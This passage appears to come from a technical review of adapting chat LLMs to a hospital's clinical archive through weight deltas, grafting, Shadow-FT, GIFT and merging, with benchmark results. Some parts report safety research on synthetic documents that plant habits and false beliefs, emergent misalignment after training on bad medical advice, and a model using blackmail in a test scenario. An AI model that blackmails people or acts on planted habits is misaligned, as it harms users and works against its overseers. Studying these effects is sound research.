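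In Huang and colleagues' own model, adding the chat weight difference alone beat both training orders that used only instruction tuning. Its lead over the chat-first model was 0.57 without a system prompt but only 0.15 with one, and the smaller lead could easily be chance on 80 questions. In Chinese-LLaMA, instruction tuning beat adding the weight difference, perhaps because the Chinese-LLaMA team had better tuning data.

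Instruction tuning followed by adding the full delta scored higher than either one alone in every column. The instruction tuning might teach the hospital's model its house style or usual report formats, while the delta supplies general chat behaviour. Meta's delta also includes the effects of reinforcement learning, which neither set of Chinese instruction data could provide.

In a later experiment with a 7B model, adding the delta also preserved most of the chat model's English performance. The original chat model scored 7.91 on the English questions. A base model trained on Chinese text and Chinese instructions scored 1.64, while one trained on Chinese text with the delta added scored 7.04. The delta version also scored slightly higher in Chinese, at 6.58 against 6.33.

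Huang and colleagues also used a Chinese exam covering 66 subjects to check whether adding the delta erased knowledge. The adapted 7B model scored 25.9% before the addition and 26.9% after it, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model largely kept what it had learned, but the exam can't detect a loss of knowledge in a model that showed almost none before the addition.

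The delta sometimes restored too much of the original chat model. With the full delta, Chinese-LLaMA responded in Chinese to only 65% of the Vicuna questions and 21% of the prompts in a safety test. Halving the delta raised both figures to nearly 100%, but the helpfulness score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Half the delta was apparently not enough to turn that base model into an assistant. The instruction-tuned version, which could already answer questions, scored 7.89 with half the delta.

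Adding the delta at half strength can work on an untuned base model, though. Breeze is a Mistral 7B model with further Chinese training and a different vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues left its input and output layers out of the addition. With half of Mistral's delta, Breeze scored 7.77, above the 7.34 of its own instruction-tuned version. Adding the delta also worked in Korean, where an adapted Llama 2 model scored 6.08 with the delta and 4.15 with instruction tuning.

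The hospital isn't changing the model's language, but the delta might bring back other behaviors, such as answering a doctor's technical question with advice written for patients.

### Llama 3 after a billion tokens of news

Jindal and colleagues, who trained both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on news, also added the chat delta to the news-trained base model. The resulting model scored on average 4 points higher than the news-trained chat model after 500 million tokens, and 5 points higher after a billion. If the hospital looked only at these averages, it would choose the delta.

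On one test, strict-format GSM8K, the score fell sharply, from 75.0 for Meta's chat model to 49.5 for the news-trained base model with the delta added. Adding the delta to the original base model reproduces Meta's chat model, so the whole fall comes from the news training. The final score is almost identical to the original base model's 49.2, and lower than the 55.4 that the chat model scored after training directly on a billion tokens of news.

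Part of the fall may again come from right answers in the wrong format, but a doctor who needed a dose calculation in a fixed format would still notice. The fall barely shows in the average, which covers 16 scores, four of them from IFEval. A fall of 25.5 points in one score lowers the average by only 1.6 points.

Jindal and colleagues also added deltas from neighbouring model generations and compared the results with real alignment training. The table shows strict whole-prompt scores on IFEval.

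| Base model | Base alone | With the other generation's delta | Developer's own chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 14.1 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17.7 | 18.9 | 22.0 |

Adding the borrowed chat weight difference gave the Llama models most or all of the effect of real alignment training, but it had little effect on the small Qwen models. Size may be the reason, since Jindal and colleagues say that results vary noticeably at around 1.5 billion parameters. Or the two Qwen generations may be less closely related than the two Llama generations.

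The researchers also tried the method on DocChat, a version of the Llama 3 8B base model that the chip company Cerebras had tuned to answer questions about documents. Adding the Llama 3 delta raised DocChat's strict IFEval score from 20.9 to 32.9, and adding the Llama 3.1 delta raised it to 39.7. *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), a post about a later version of the research, says that adding the delta doesn't harm DocChat's ability to answer questions about documents. The original paper can't confirm this because it reports DocChat's results only on general benchmarks.

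The post also claims that instruction tuning needs nearly 2,000 times as much computation as the delta method. That figure uses Jindal and colleagues' inflated estimate for instruction tuning and assumes only 100 million tokens of domain text. With the hospital's three billion tokens and a tenth of the estimated instruction tuning, the ratio would be about seven. That saving is still worthwhile, but not having to collect instruction data should matter more to the hospital.

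### ParamΔ: a new document and a medical model

Cao and colleagues at Meta tested the method on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They continued pretraining each base model on a document that was new to it, added Meta's chat delta, and asked the resulting model 60 questions about the document. A Llama 3.1 70B chat model was given the document and graded the answers.

| Test | 8B chat model | 8B, new text and delta | 70B chat model | 70B, new text and delta |
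| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on the new document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| BFCL, calling software tools | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
| MGSM, arithmetic in several languages | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

Both models learned the single document and kept most of their general ability, but the smaller one lost 7 to 11 points on code, tool use and multilingual arithmetic. Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be imperfect transfer, differences in the test setup, or the lack of a final stage with a falling learning rate. Losses like these would follow from the curvature argument if code and tool use depend on directions in which the chat loss curves sharply, but the argument gives no way to identify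 such skills in advance.

The small IFEval gains mean little. The scores all match, within rounding, whole numbers of prompts out of 130, which suggests that the team used only part of the 541-prompt test. If so, the 8B model's gain is three more correct replies.

Cao and colleagues also show that one can predict the new base model's test score after the chat weight difference is added. The prediction is the model's score before the addition plus the number of points that alignment training gained on the old base. Across more than 500 results for each model size, this sum explained over 99% of the variation in the actual scores. However, the scores range from near zero to over 90, so the predictions can explain almost all of that variation and still miss by ten points on one test.

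In their comparison of a borrowed delta with real alignment training, the delta passed on what the older alignment training had taught and very little more. When they added the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 8B base model, it scored 28.9 on MATH and 51.9 on API-Bank, a tool-use test. Llama 3's chat model had scored 27.6 and 48.9, while Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model scored 49.7 and 82.1.

Jindal and colleagues tested the same combination. They measured 29.4 on IFEval for the merged model and 35.5 for the real chat model, while Cao and colleagues measured 72.3 and 71.5. The merged weights should be identical, so the disagreement must come from how the teams ran the test. The hospital should therefore compare its candidates on its own test setup rather than rely on published scores.

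Cao and colleagues' medical experiment started from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which its developers had already instruction-tuned on medical data, so its weight difference from the Llama 3 base contains both medical knowledge and chat behaviour. Cao and colleagues added this difference to the Llama 3.1 base model, once at full strength and once at half strength alongside half of Meta's Llama 3.1 weight difference.

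| Test | Llama 3 chat | Medical model | Llama 3.1 base, medical difference | Llama 3.1 base, half of each difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical knowledge | 75.1 | 94.3 | 89.4 | 85.7 |
| Professional medicine | 77.2 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 40.8 |

Mixing the two weight differences lost some of the medical advantage but greatly improved general performance. The medical gains should be treated with caution, because an 8B model that scores 94% on clinical knowledge may well have seen some of the test questions. The trade-off is still useful to the hospital, which could adjust it within minutes after training.

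### RE-Adapt and the strength of the delta

Fleshman and Van Durme make this adjustment part of the method. Their formula scales both changes:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha D_{\text{base}} + \beta C.$$

They trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on news articles from 2020, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA. They then tested the models on 21,681 questions about the articles and on general questions from Natural Questions, an unrelated set. Setting both strengths to 0.5 worked well for all three models. The scores below measure how much of the reference answer appears in the reply.

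| Model | Test | Chat model | Chat model trained on news | RE-Adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | News questions | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | General questions | 46 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | News questions | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | General questions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | News questions | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | General questions | 33 | 27 | 37 |

Training the Llama and Mistral chat models directly on news made them worse at general questions, while RE-Adapt made them better. Some of that improvement didn't come from the news, because Llama 3's general score also rose when Fleshman and Van Durme weakened its chat delta without any further training. Their table doesn't include a directly trained chat model with its alignment weakened in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from training the base model and how much from weakening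 the delta.

The scoring rule also checks only whether a reply contains the reference answer, so a model that rambles has more chances to mention the right name and isn't penalised for the extra text. Half strength could therefore score well here and still produce an assistant that ignores a request for one short sentence. Irsoy and Cheng (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, similarly found that weakening instruction tuning improved models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt but lowered their AlpacaEval scores.

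Cao and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 while adding the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base models. Most scores peaked near 1.0, which is full strength, and changed little on either side. These base models had no extra domain training, so the results don't show how strong the delta should be after a large domain update. The hospital could start at 1.0, try 0.75 and 0.5, and judge each version on IFEval, clinical questions and refusals.

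Domain training helped Llama 3 even with retrieval. When Fleshman and Van Durme gave it the news passage containing the answer along with each question, the chat model scored 57 and the RE-Adapt version 71. The hospital could therefore use both, training the assistant on its archive and letting it look up current guidelines. Gemma didn't benefit, as its RE-Adapt version scored 55 and its chat model 56.

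### Adding a reasoning model's weight difference

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and training one takes far more effort than ordinary instruction tuning. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, tried to transfer this ability by adding a weight difference. They subtracted the weights of a 32B Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a version fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, and added the difference to EZO, a Japanese adaptation of the same Qwen model. They tested the result on 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

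| Model | Correct in Japanese | Correct in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EZO alone | 4 | 7 |
| With 25% of the reasoning difference | 6 | 8 |
| With 50% | 7 | 13 |
| With 75% | 10 | 15 |
| With 100% | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B, the original reasoning model | 9 | 14 |

The steady rise suggests the addition transferred something. But the team ran each model only once on 30 problems and counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers, and a long solution contains many of them. If stronger versions wrote longer solutions, they had more chances to include the right number by accident.

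EZO had also learned Japanese from instruction data, whereas the hospital's base model would have learned from raw clinical text. Reasoning might be more fragile than ordinary conversation because the model has to stay on track for thousands of tokens. A sensible first test would be to add the difference and count how many of the resulting model's solutions reach an answer at all.

### Transferring the delta as text

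If the hospital's preferred chat model has a different architecture from its adapted base model, it can't add the weights. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, turn the effect of the delta into training data instead. Their method, CoDIT, compares a chat model with its own base version while writing a reply. For each possible next token $v$, it computes

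$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{chat}}(v) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

and picks the token with the highest score, considering only tokens that the chat model finds reasonably likely.

Suppose the chat model gives "The" a probability of 50% as the first word of a reply and "Adults" 30%, while the base model gives them 40% and 5%. "The" scores $\log(0.50/0.40)$, about 0.2, and "Adults" scores $\log(0.30/0.05)$, about 1.8. CoDIT chooses "Adults", because alignment training raised its probability much more. For a small delta, a first-order approximation gives

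$$s(v) \approx C^\top \nabla \log P_{\text{base}}(v),$$

so the method prefers tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as the delta.

Ichinose and colleagues generated replies to about 250,000 English prompts and used them to instruction-tune base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all nine pairings of a chat model and a base model they tried, the base model scored higher on WildBench, a test built from real conversations, when tuned on CoDIT replies than on replies the chat model wrote normally. With a 27B Gemma model writing the replies, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 54.1 with CoDIT and 48.3 without it. Results on MT-Bench, a smaller test, were mixed.

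None of these base models had extra domain training, but the method should also suit a model that has had it. The hospital would instruction-tune its adapted weights on the generated replies, so each step would include the curvature correction that simple addition leaves out. It would have to pay to generate the replies and train again, and it would still need a chat model whose developer has released the matching base version.

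## Learning the domain update on the base model or on the chat model

Adding the chat delta and training the chat model directly both produce the chat model plus a domain update, which is $D_{\text{base}}$ in the first case and $D_{\text{chat}}$ in the second. The hospital runs the same training on the same archive in both cases, and the only difference is which checkpoint it starts from. In Jindal and colleagues' news experiment, training the base model worked better on average. Newer experiments isolate this choice and test for kinds of damage that ordinary benchmarks miss.

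### What the chat model's update contains

The quadratic approximation used earlier for alignment training also works for domain training. In one direction among the weights, let $h$ now be the curvature of the loss on domain text and $c$ the chat delta. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the two updates are related by

$$D_{\text{chat}} = D_{\text{base}} - \bigl[1-(1-\eta h)^k\bigr]\,c.$$

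Training on the domain text pulls the base and chat models towards the same value, which shrinks the difference between them. Because that difference comes from alignment training, the chat model's update, unlike the base model's, partly reverses that training.

Weight 3 in the earlier example was 2.00 in the base model and 1.70 in the chat model. Suppose 2.20 would suit the clinical text best, and training moves each model's weight halfway to that value. The base model's weight rises to 2.10 and the chat model's to 1.95, which halves the gap from 0.30 to 0.15. Adding the base model's change of 0.10 to the chat model's original weight instead gives 1.80, which keeps the gap at 0.30.

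In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same pull in a real model. When they tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B on the same data, the chat model's loss started 22.6% higher and its first gradient was 3.25 times as large. The chat model had further to move, and part of that movement probably undid its alignment training.

### Forty thousand documents about an invented company

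The most detailed comparison is *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). It studies synthetic documents, which safety researchers use to give a model a chosen belief or habit. The main experiments cover four habits, such as putting animal welfare ahead of the user's request. For each habit, about 40,000 reports, letters and news articles describe PRISM-4, an invented language model from an invented company, behaving that way.

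The training resembles the hospital's, with plain next-token prediction and no chat template, although it updates only a LoRA adapter. The team trained one adapter on the chat model. It trained another on the base model and added it to the chat model, which it calls grafting. It then measured five things, all reported here out of 100:

- Belief in the taught content: the model completes sentences such as "Is PRISM-4 real or fictional? It is". The score is the probability of "real" relative to "fictional", averaged over several wordings.
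- Separation of real from made-up: the same test covers 50 real things, such as penicillin, and 47 made-up names, such as the drug "tavoxidine". The score is the average for the real things minus the average for the made-up ones. The team calls a fall in separation reality drift. It also tests 49 well-known fictional characters, places and things.
- Preference coherence: the model chooses between many pairs from a list of 500 items, and the team fits a statistical model to the choices. If $P$ is the fitted probability of preferring one item to another, the score is the average of $|2P-1|$. A 90% preference counts as 0.8 and a coin toss as 0.
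- Capability: an average of science questions, general knowledge, IFEval and calls to software tools.
- Expression: a judge model answers six yes-or-no questions about each of 200 replies, to see whether the model acts on the habit.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Qwen, trained on chat model | Qwen, grafted | Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | Llama, trained on chat model | Llama, grafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
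| Belief in taught content | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Real minus made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Real minus fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Preference coherence | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Capability | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Expression | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Both methods taught the models that PRISM-4 exists, but direct training also made them worse at telling real things from made-up ones. Grafting avoided 68% of that loss in Qwen and 78% in Llama. The untouched Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 55% for the directly trained model. On Llama, capability measures alone would not have shown a difference between the two methods.

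For most wordings, the completion test compared two unlikely continuations, since the two answer words together usually had less than 5% of the probability. So Nutter and colleagues also let the models write replies and had a judge model assess them. Excluding unclear replies, Qwen treated made-up names as real 58% of the time after direct training, 10% after grafting and 1% when untouched. The difference between the methods is real, and the completion test, if anything, understated it in this case.

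A much simpler precaution also helped the directly trained models. The team put a fixed tag at the start of every document and left the tag out of the loss, so the model could associate the content with the tag. Qwen's average belief in made-up names after direct training fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, although expression also fell by 12.8 points. In grafted models, average belief fell from 23.2% to 9.7%. The hospital could add such a tag to its archive with almost no effort.

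### Weaker expression, and a fairer comparison

Grafting's main drawback was a smaller gain in Llama's expression score, which rose by 15 points with grafting and 47 with direct training, even though the grafted model was slightly more confident that PRISM-4 exists. The gap between the two methods was widest, at 48 points, on whether an ordinary assistant would have given much the same answer. The clinical equivalent would be an assistant that can recite the hospital's protocol but gives generic advice when a doctor describes a patient.

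Weak expression also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that stronger expression often comes with more damage, so the grafted models may have kept more of their coherence partly because they changed less.

Their false-fact experiment handles this better. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents asserting one of five false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. They then looked for the earliest point in direct training at which the chat model believed the claim as strongly as the grafted model did.

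| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claim | Capability | Real minus made-up | Preference coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained on chat model, full run | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Trained on chat model, stopped at equal belief | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

When belief was nearly equal, the grafted model had lost less than one point of capability, while the directly trained model had lost more than twelve. Direct training reached that level of belief 25% to 38% of the way through the run, by which point most of the damage had happened. Stopping there may exaggerate the damage, because the learning rate was still high. But when the team let the run finish and then scaled down the update, separation was 68.7 and coherence 38.0, still well short of the grafted model.

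In the full direct run, the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four answer options, fell from 62.1 to 29.7, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The grafted model scored 57.9. A quarter of the training examples were ordinary instructions and replies, but this amount of replay did not protect the chat model.

### Comparison with genuine instruction tuning

Grafting is meant to imitate the base-first order without repeating the alignment training. To test how well it does this, Nutter and colleagues trained all the weights of the Qwen3-14B base model on equal amounts of synthetic animal-welfare documents and general web text, then instruction-tuned it on 200,000 examples. A control model had the same training, but with more web text in place of the synthetic documents.

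The control served as the chat model for the other two methods. For direct training, the team trained the control on the synthetic documents. For grafting, the team subtracted the weights of the base model trained only on web text from those of the base model trained on the mixture, to isolate the effect of the synthetic documents. They then added the difference to the control's weights.

| Measure | Control | Documents, then instruction tuning | Instruction tuning, then documents | Grafted |
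| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Preference coherence | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| IFEval | 45.3 | 49.0 | 36.8 | 44.0 |

All three methods raised belief in the taught content from 53 to about 95. The genuine base-first order did the least damage, raising belief in made-up names by only 5 points over the control. That belief was 50 after grafting and 61 after direct training, so grafting avoided about a third of the drift, much less than in the adapter experiments. The grafted model also scored well below the genuine base-first model on MMLU and GSM8K.

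The GSM8K collapse, which seems the strongest argument against training the chat model directly, depends heavily on the learning rate. At a fifth of the main rate, the directly trained model scored 87 on GSM8K and 56.7 on expression, beating the genuine base-first model on expression with no loss of arithmetic. The team tried the lower rates with only one seed and compared only these two scores, so nobody knows how much reality drift remained. A hospital that wants to train its chat model should try a lower rate before ruling out direct training.

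The team's own instruction tuning was also light. The control scored 45.3 on IFEval, while Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B scored 81.8 in the false-facts experiment. Commercial alignment training might protect a model better, or the model might lose more because it starts from a higher level.

The grafted model expressed the habit far more than the genuine one, probably because no instruction tuning came afterwards to weaken it. A test on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave a similar result. Another team had trained the model on documents about good AI conduct, and after instruction tuning it still used blackmail in 31.5% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 37% for its control. The grafted version did so in 1.2%. Grafting may therefore keep more of the hospital's domain update than the full base-first order would, but it is a poor way to estimate how much would survive real instruction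 tuning.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints and DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint after each training stage of Olmo 3, so Nutter and colleagues could test whether any earlier checkpoint would work as a starting point. They trained four adapters on the animal-welfare documents, one from each of four checkpoints of the 32B model: before instruction tuning, after instruction tuning, after preference training, and at the end of training. They then added each adapter to the final Instruct model.

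The untouched model scored 61.3 on preference coherence and 72.1 on separation. With the adapter trained before instruction tuning, it scored 63.4 and 69.5. With any of the other three, coherence fell to between 31.9 and 44.2, and separation to between 41.8 and 48.7. An adapter trained right after instruction tuning was hardly safer than one trained on the finished model, so the benefit comes from training the adapter before any instruction tuning. If a developer releases only an early instruction-tuned checkpoint, the hospital shouldn't expect it to work as a substitute for the base model.

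However, Olmo learned much less from the base adapter than from direct training. Belief in the taught content rose from 24.4 to only 48.3 with the adapter, compared with 92.6 with direct training. When the models answered in their own words, the directly trained one treated PRISM-4 or its maker as real 90% of the time, and the one with the base adapter never did. Some of the coherence therefore survived because the documents had little effect. The transfer worked better on the reasoning version of Olmo 3, where belief reached 73.7 with the base adapter and 88.6 with direct training.

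Olmo's written replies also cast doubt on the completion test, because the drift it measures doesn't always appear in what the user reads. On that test, the directly trained Instruct model gave famous fictional names a 39.8% chance of being real, but it treated them as real in only 2% of its replies, the same as the untouched model.

Grafting made less difference on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. The table shows the results for the animal-welfare documents.

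| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Untouched | Trained on chat model | Grafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in taught content | 12.6 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Real minus made-up | 83.8 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Preference coherence | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Expression | 39.2 | 50.3 | 54.3 |

Separation fell by less than seven points even with direct training, and grafting did not reduce expression. This is too little evidence to conclude that large models are more robust, since it comes from one habit and one training run, and direct training badly damaged Llama-3.3-70B, which is also large. The team suspects that its settings, barely changed from those for the smaller models, were too weak for this one.

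### Shadow-FT and GIFT: training on tasks

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of requests and responses. Their method, Shadow-FT, tunes the base model on the pairs and adds the resulting weight change to the chat model. They justify this by the similarity of the two models' weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute differences between base and chat weights sum to only 1.6% of the two models' combined absolute weights. This similarity is weak support on its own, because the same small difference turns a text predictor into an assistant.

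Their experiments are more persuasive. They tuned models on 2,000 general examples and averaged 19 tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

| Chat model | Untouched | Tuned directly | Shadow-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
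| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |

Shadow-FT improved every model in the table, but on several its results barely differed from those of direct tuning, and on Falcon3-10B direct tuning did slightly better. None of the 19 tests measures conversation or how well a model follows precise instructions, so the scores provide little evidence about the chat behaviour the hospital wants to protect.

Tuning Llama 3.2 1B directly on 1,000 medical reasoning examples lowered its average medical score from 32.2 to 31.4, while Shadow-FT raised it to 34.9. Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding the chat model's update to the base model. This lowered the base model's score from 29.5 to 29.2, whereas tuning it directly gave 30.1. Moving an update between checkpoints doesn't seem to help by itself, which fits the idea that the base model learns a better update than the chat model does. But these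 differences are small, and several scores are near the guessing rate.

Ruan and colleagues found that plain transfer can fail on a strong chat model. After training on 2,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct averaged 21.2 with direct tuning and 38.0 with Shadow-FT, both below its original 41.3. Their method, GIFT, also trains an adapter on the base model, but first has the chat model read each reference response and record the probability $q_t$ it gives to each token. The training loss is then

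$$L_{\text{GIFT}} = -\sum_t q_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ the response's token at position $t$ and $p$ the base model's probability with the adapter. Tokens that the chat model finds unlikely have little influence on the update, which should therefore suit the chat model better when the two are combined.

GIFT raised the Qwen average to 42.9. A version that weighted tokens by the base model's probabilities instead of the chat model's reached 41.0, so most of the improvement over Shadow-FT came from giving unlikely tokens less weight, with a smaller part from using the chat model's probabilities. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on 10,000 MedMCQA questions.

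| Training | MedQA | Medical subjects in MMLU | MedMCQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.2 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Direct tuning | 50.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Shadow-FT | 65.6 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 65.1 |
| GIFT | 68.3 | 77.7 | 60.2 | 68.8 |

Shadow-FT gained ten points on MedQA, an exam it hadn't trained on, and lost 1.5 points on the exam it had trained on. New medical knowledge is unlikely to explain this pattern. A more reliable answer format is a better explanation, especially since Guo and colleagues measured 60.3 on MedQA for the older Llama 3 8B chat model without any tuning.

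GIFT's weighting could also be a problem for the hospital, for the same reason as on-policy distillation. If the chat model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the token for an unusual local dose, that token has a twentieth of its normal weight in the loss.

Conversational data may also transfer too weakly. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions. Direct training produced such behaviour in 15.0% of replies, but the grafted update produced it in 0.13%. Tripling the update's strength raised the rate to 15.8%. Shadow-FT improved results at normal strength, so weak transfer doesn't happen with every dataset. If the hospital converts its archive to dialogue and grafts the result, it should try strengths above 1 before concluding that the model has learned nothing.

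### From fourteen million tokens to three billion

Each set of habit documents contains about 14 million tokens, and the hospital's archive is more than 200 times as large. The habit documents also repeat a few claims thousands of times, whereas the archive mentions many facts only once or twice. A small adapter is enough for training on the habit documents but may not be enough for the archive.

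According to the quadratic formula, direct training removes more of the chat delta with every step, while grafting removes none, so the advantage of training on the base model should grow with the archive. But a longer run also makes $D_{\text{base}}$ larger, and a larger domain update disturbs chat behaviour more when the hospital adds it. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger. When Nutter and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B, grafting avoided a smaller share of the reality drift than in their adapter experiments with that model.

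The billion-token evidence is also mixed. Jindal and colleagues got a better average score when they learned the update on the base model, but a worse score on strict-format GSM8K. Learning the update on the base model would probably also give a better average on clinical text, but the advantage can't be assumed to be the same size or to hold for any particular skill.

Reality drift may be milder with a real archive, because discharge letters mostly mention drugs that exist. Synthetic documents present invented companies and products as real, which could easily teach a model to accept any unfamiliar name. As a quick test, the hospital can invent fifty drug names and ask the assistant about them before and after training. It could run the same test on two small trial models, one that learned the update on the base model and one that learned it on the chat model, and compare them once both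 answer the same share of clinical questions correctly.

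## Merging an adapted chat model with its original

The hospital can train its domain update on the base model only if the developer has released that model. If it has to train the chat model directly, it can repair some of the damage by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original chat model.

### Why teams start from a chat model

A model family may have base versions for some sizes but not others. Alibaba released base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but not of Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, has a base version, which Nutter and colleagues needed in order to graft an update onto the model. The hospital should check that the exact size it wants has a base version before planning to use one.

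Recent chat models also owe much of their reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation to repeat. The model has to write new solutions at every training step. A long solution takes thousands of passes through the network (Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*). When Thomson Reuters and its partners adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and news work, they started from the chat version to keep the abilities that Alibaba's later training had given it (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*).

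### What averaging does to the domain update

Let $a$ be the share of the adapted model in the merge. Since the adapted model is $W_{\text{chat}} + D_{\text{chat}}$, a linear merge with the original gives

$$(1-a)\,W_{\text{chat}} + a\,(W_{\text{chat}} + D_{\text{chat}}) = W_{\text{chat}} + a\,D_{\text{chat}}.$$

Merging an adapted chat model with its original produces the original model with a smaller domain update. This restores chat behaviour only by undoing part of the training, which also removes the same fraction of what the model learned about medicine.

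Merging can still be worthwhile. Under the quadratic approximation, the damage to chat behaviour is proportional to $a^2$. If training reached the lowest loss on domain text along the line between the two models, the merged model keeps $1-(1-a)^2$ of the improvement. At $a = 0.5$, it keeps three quarters of the improvement and a quarter of the damage. If training stopped well short of that minimum, the merged model would keep less of the improvement, perhaps only half.

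However, merging can't separate useful changes from harmful ones. In the earlier example, clinical training raised the chat model's weight 3 from 1.70 to 1.95, and 0.15 of that change reversed its alignment training. A half-and-half merge gives 1.825, which halves both the reversal and the useful change of 0.10. Grafting would keep the full 0.10 without the reversal.

Nutter and colleagues' false-fact experiment supports this. They scaled down a finished update, which is the same operation as a linear merge, and the resulting chat model fell well short of the grafted one. If the hospital has the base model, it should try grafting first.

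Many published merges combine an adapted model with a chat model that was not its starting point. If a team trains the base model, instruction-tunes it and then merges it with the developer's chat model, the result is

$$(1-a)\,W_{\text{chat}} + a\,(W_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{base}} + I) = W_{\text{base}} + a\,(D_{\text{base}} + I) + (1-a)\,C.$$

This merge scales down the team's own training and adds part of the chat delta. RE-Adapt usually sets both strengths to 0.5, which is the same as averaging the domain-trained base model and the chat model.

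Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, did something similar for Tajik. They trained LoRA adapters and the input embeddings of Gemma 3 on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, then instruction-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic examples in the style of a teacher. Finally, they linearly merged their model with Google's chat version at a ratio of 80/20 to recover general abilities. They say they started from the base Gemma 3 model, so the second formula applies.

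### Spherical interpolation

Many teams merge along an arc, by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), instead of taking a plain average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors, and $W_{\text{adapted}}$ is the trained model, the merged weights are

$$W = \frac{\sin((1-a)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_{\text{chat}} + \frac{\sin(a\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_{\text{adapted}}.$$

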